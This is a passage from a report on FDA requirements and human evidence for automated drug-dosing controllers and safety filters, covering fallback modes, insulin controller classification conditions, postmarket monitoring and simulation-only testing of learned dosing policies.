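Several other recommendations correspond to parts of a safety filter. FDA suggests limits on the dose, on how fast it changes and on the total delivered over time, including drug that has not yet taken effect. It also recommends a *fallback mode* that the device switches to when it detects a fault, such as a fixed infusion rate if a sensor comes loose. A backup plan could serve as the fallback mode only if it remained safe without new readings, which excludes any plan that relies on feedback to keep the tube narrow.

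FDA also warns that a device can hide a patient's decline by holding a measurement steady. If a patient's kidneys fail in the running example, a good controller keeps the drug level on target by giving less and less of the drug. No alarm sounds, although the falling dose is a clear sign of trouble. FDA therefore recommends that the device display current and past doses. For a safety filter, it would also make sense to display how often the filter overrides the policy, since a sudden rise suggests that the patient no longer matches the model.

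The 2023 document gives no specific advice on machine learning, but it tells companies that use machine learning to discuss their design and test plans with the agency.

For automated insulin controllers, binding requirements exist. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) made permanent a decision of December 2019 on Control-IQ, a controller from the company Tandem. Manufacturers of similar devices can now use a simpler approval route if they meet these conditions, among others:

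- Clinical data must represent how the device performs in the intended users and in realistic situations.
- If FDA considers it necessary, the manufacturer must collect data after the launch to detect rare harms.
- The label must report how often severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis occurred in the clinical study, and must name any group for which the device is known to be unsafe.
- The label must advise against use in children unless data show that they can use the device safely.

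The rule sets no minimum number of patients and no required probability of staying within limits. The FDA's earlier draft guidance on artificial pancreas systems was also flexible about patient numbers and trial length, according to CenterWatch's *FDA issues draft guidance for artificial pancreas device systems*.

Monitoring after launch matters because few device trials could be large enough to rule out rare harms. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one patient in 1,000 suffers a certain harm, a trial would need about 3,000 patients and no cases. A widely used pump can have that many users soon after launch. The requirement to name unsafe groups also gives information that a population guarantee does not, although a manufacturer can name only the groups that somebody has studied.

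### What has been tried on people

People with diabetes already use controllers that regulators have cleared under this rule. FDA (2025) cleared the algorithm of the Omnipod 5, a pump system that adjusts insulin based on recent sensor readings. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) covers Medtronic's Predictive Low Glucose Technology, which belongs partly to a category of software that FDA describes as suspending and resuming insulin delivery. Suspending insulin because of a predicted low is the closest thing in routine use to a safety filter with a backup plan, but it provides no evidence about tubes, chance constraints or learned policies.

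The main controller in Hosseinzadeh's comparison is a conventional feedback controller scaled to the patient's lean body mass. Clinicians have used it in more than 100 anaesthesia cases. It anaesthetised patients fast enough, but some needed treatment for low blood pressure, a harm that all three safety methods should prevent. Hosseinzadeh compared those methods only in simulation.

Other parts of the method have met real patients only through recordings:

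| Part | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Discarding patient models that do not fit (Yousefi and colleagues) | Recorded propofol data |
| Choosing among parallel patient models | Recorded inductions of anaesthesia |
| Predicting blood pressure during fluid treatment (Estiri and Mirinejad) | Six recorded sessions with healthy volunteers |
| Learned sepsis policy with constraints (Yan and colleagues) | Hospital records |

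Recordings can test a prediction because they include the patient's response to the recorded dose, but they can't fully test a filter because they don't show how the patient would have responded to the different doses it would have given. The evidence for the tubes for insulin, the learned insulin policies with filters, and Kwon and colleagues' shield comes only from simulations. No published study appears to have tested the complete method, a learned dosing policy with projection onto probabilistic tightened limits, on people.

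In a first trial, a clinician could confirm each dose. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a scale of autonomy for clinical AI that separates systems that need a person to confirm every action from systems that act alone within set bounds. The proposal is general and does not include a test of a dosing system. Heparin would suit confirmation, since clinicians already review the dose every four to six hours. An insulin pump makes 288 decisions a day, many of them while the patient sleeps, so its filter would have to work without confirmation from the start.
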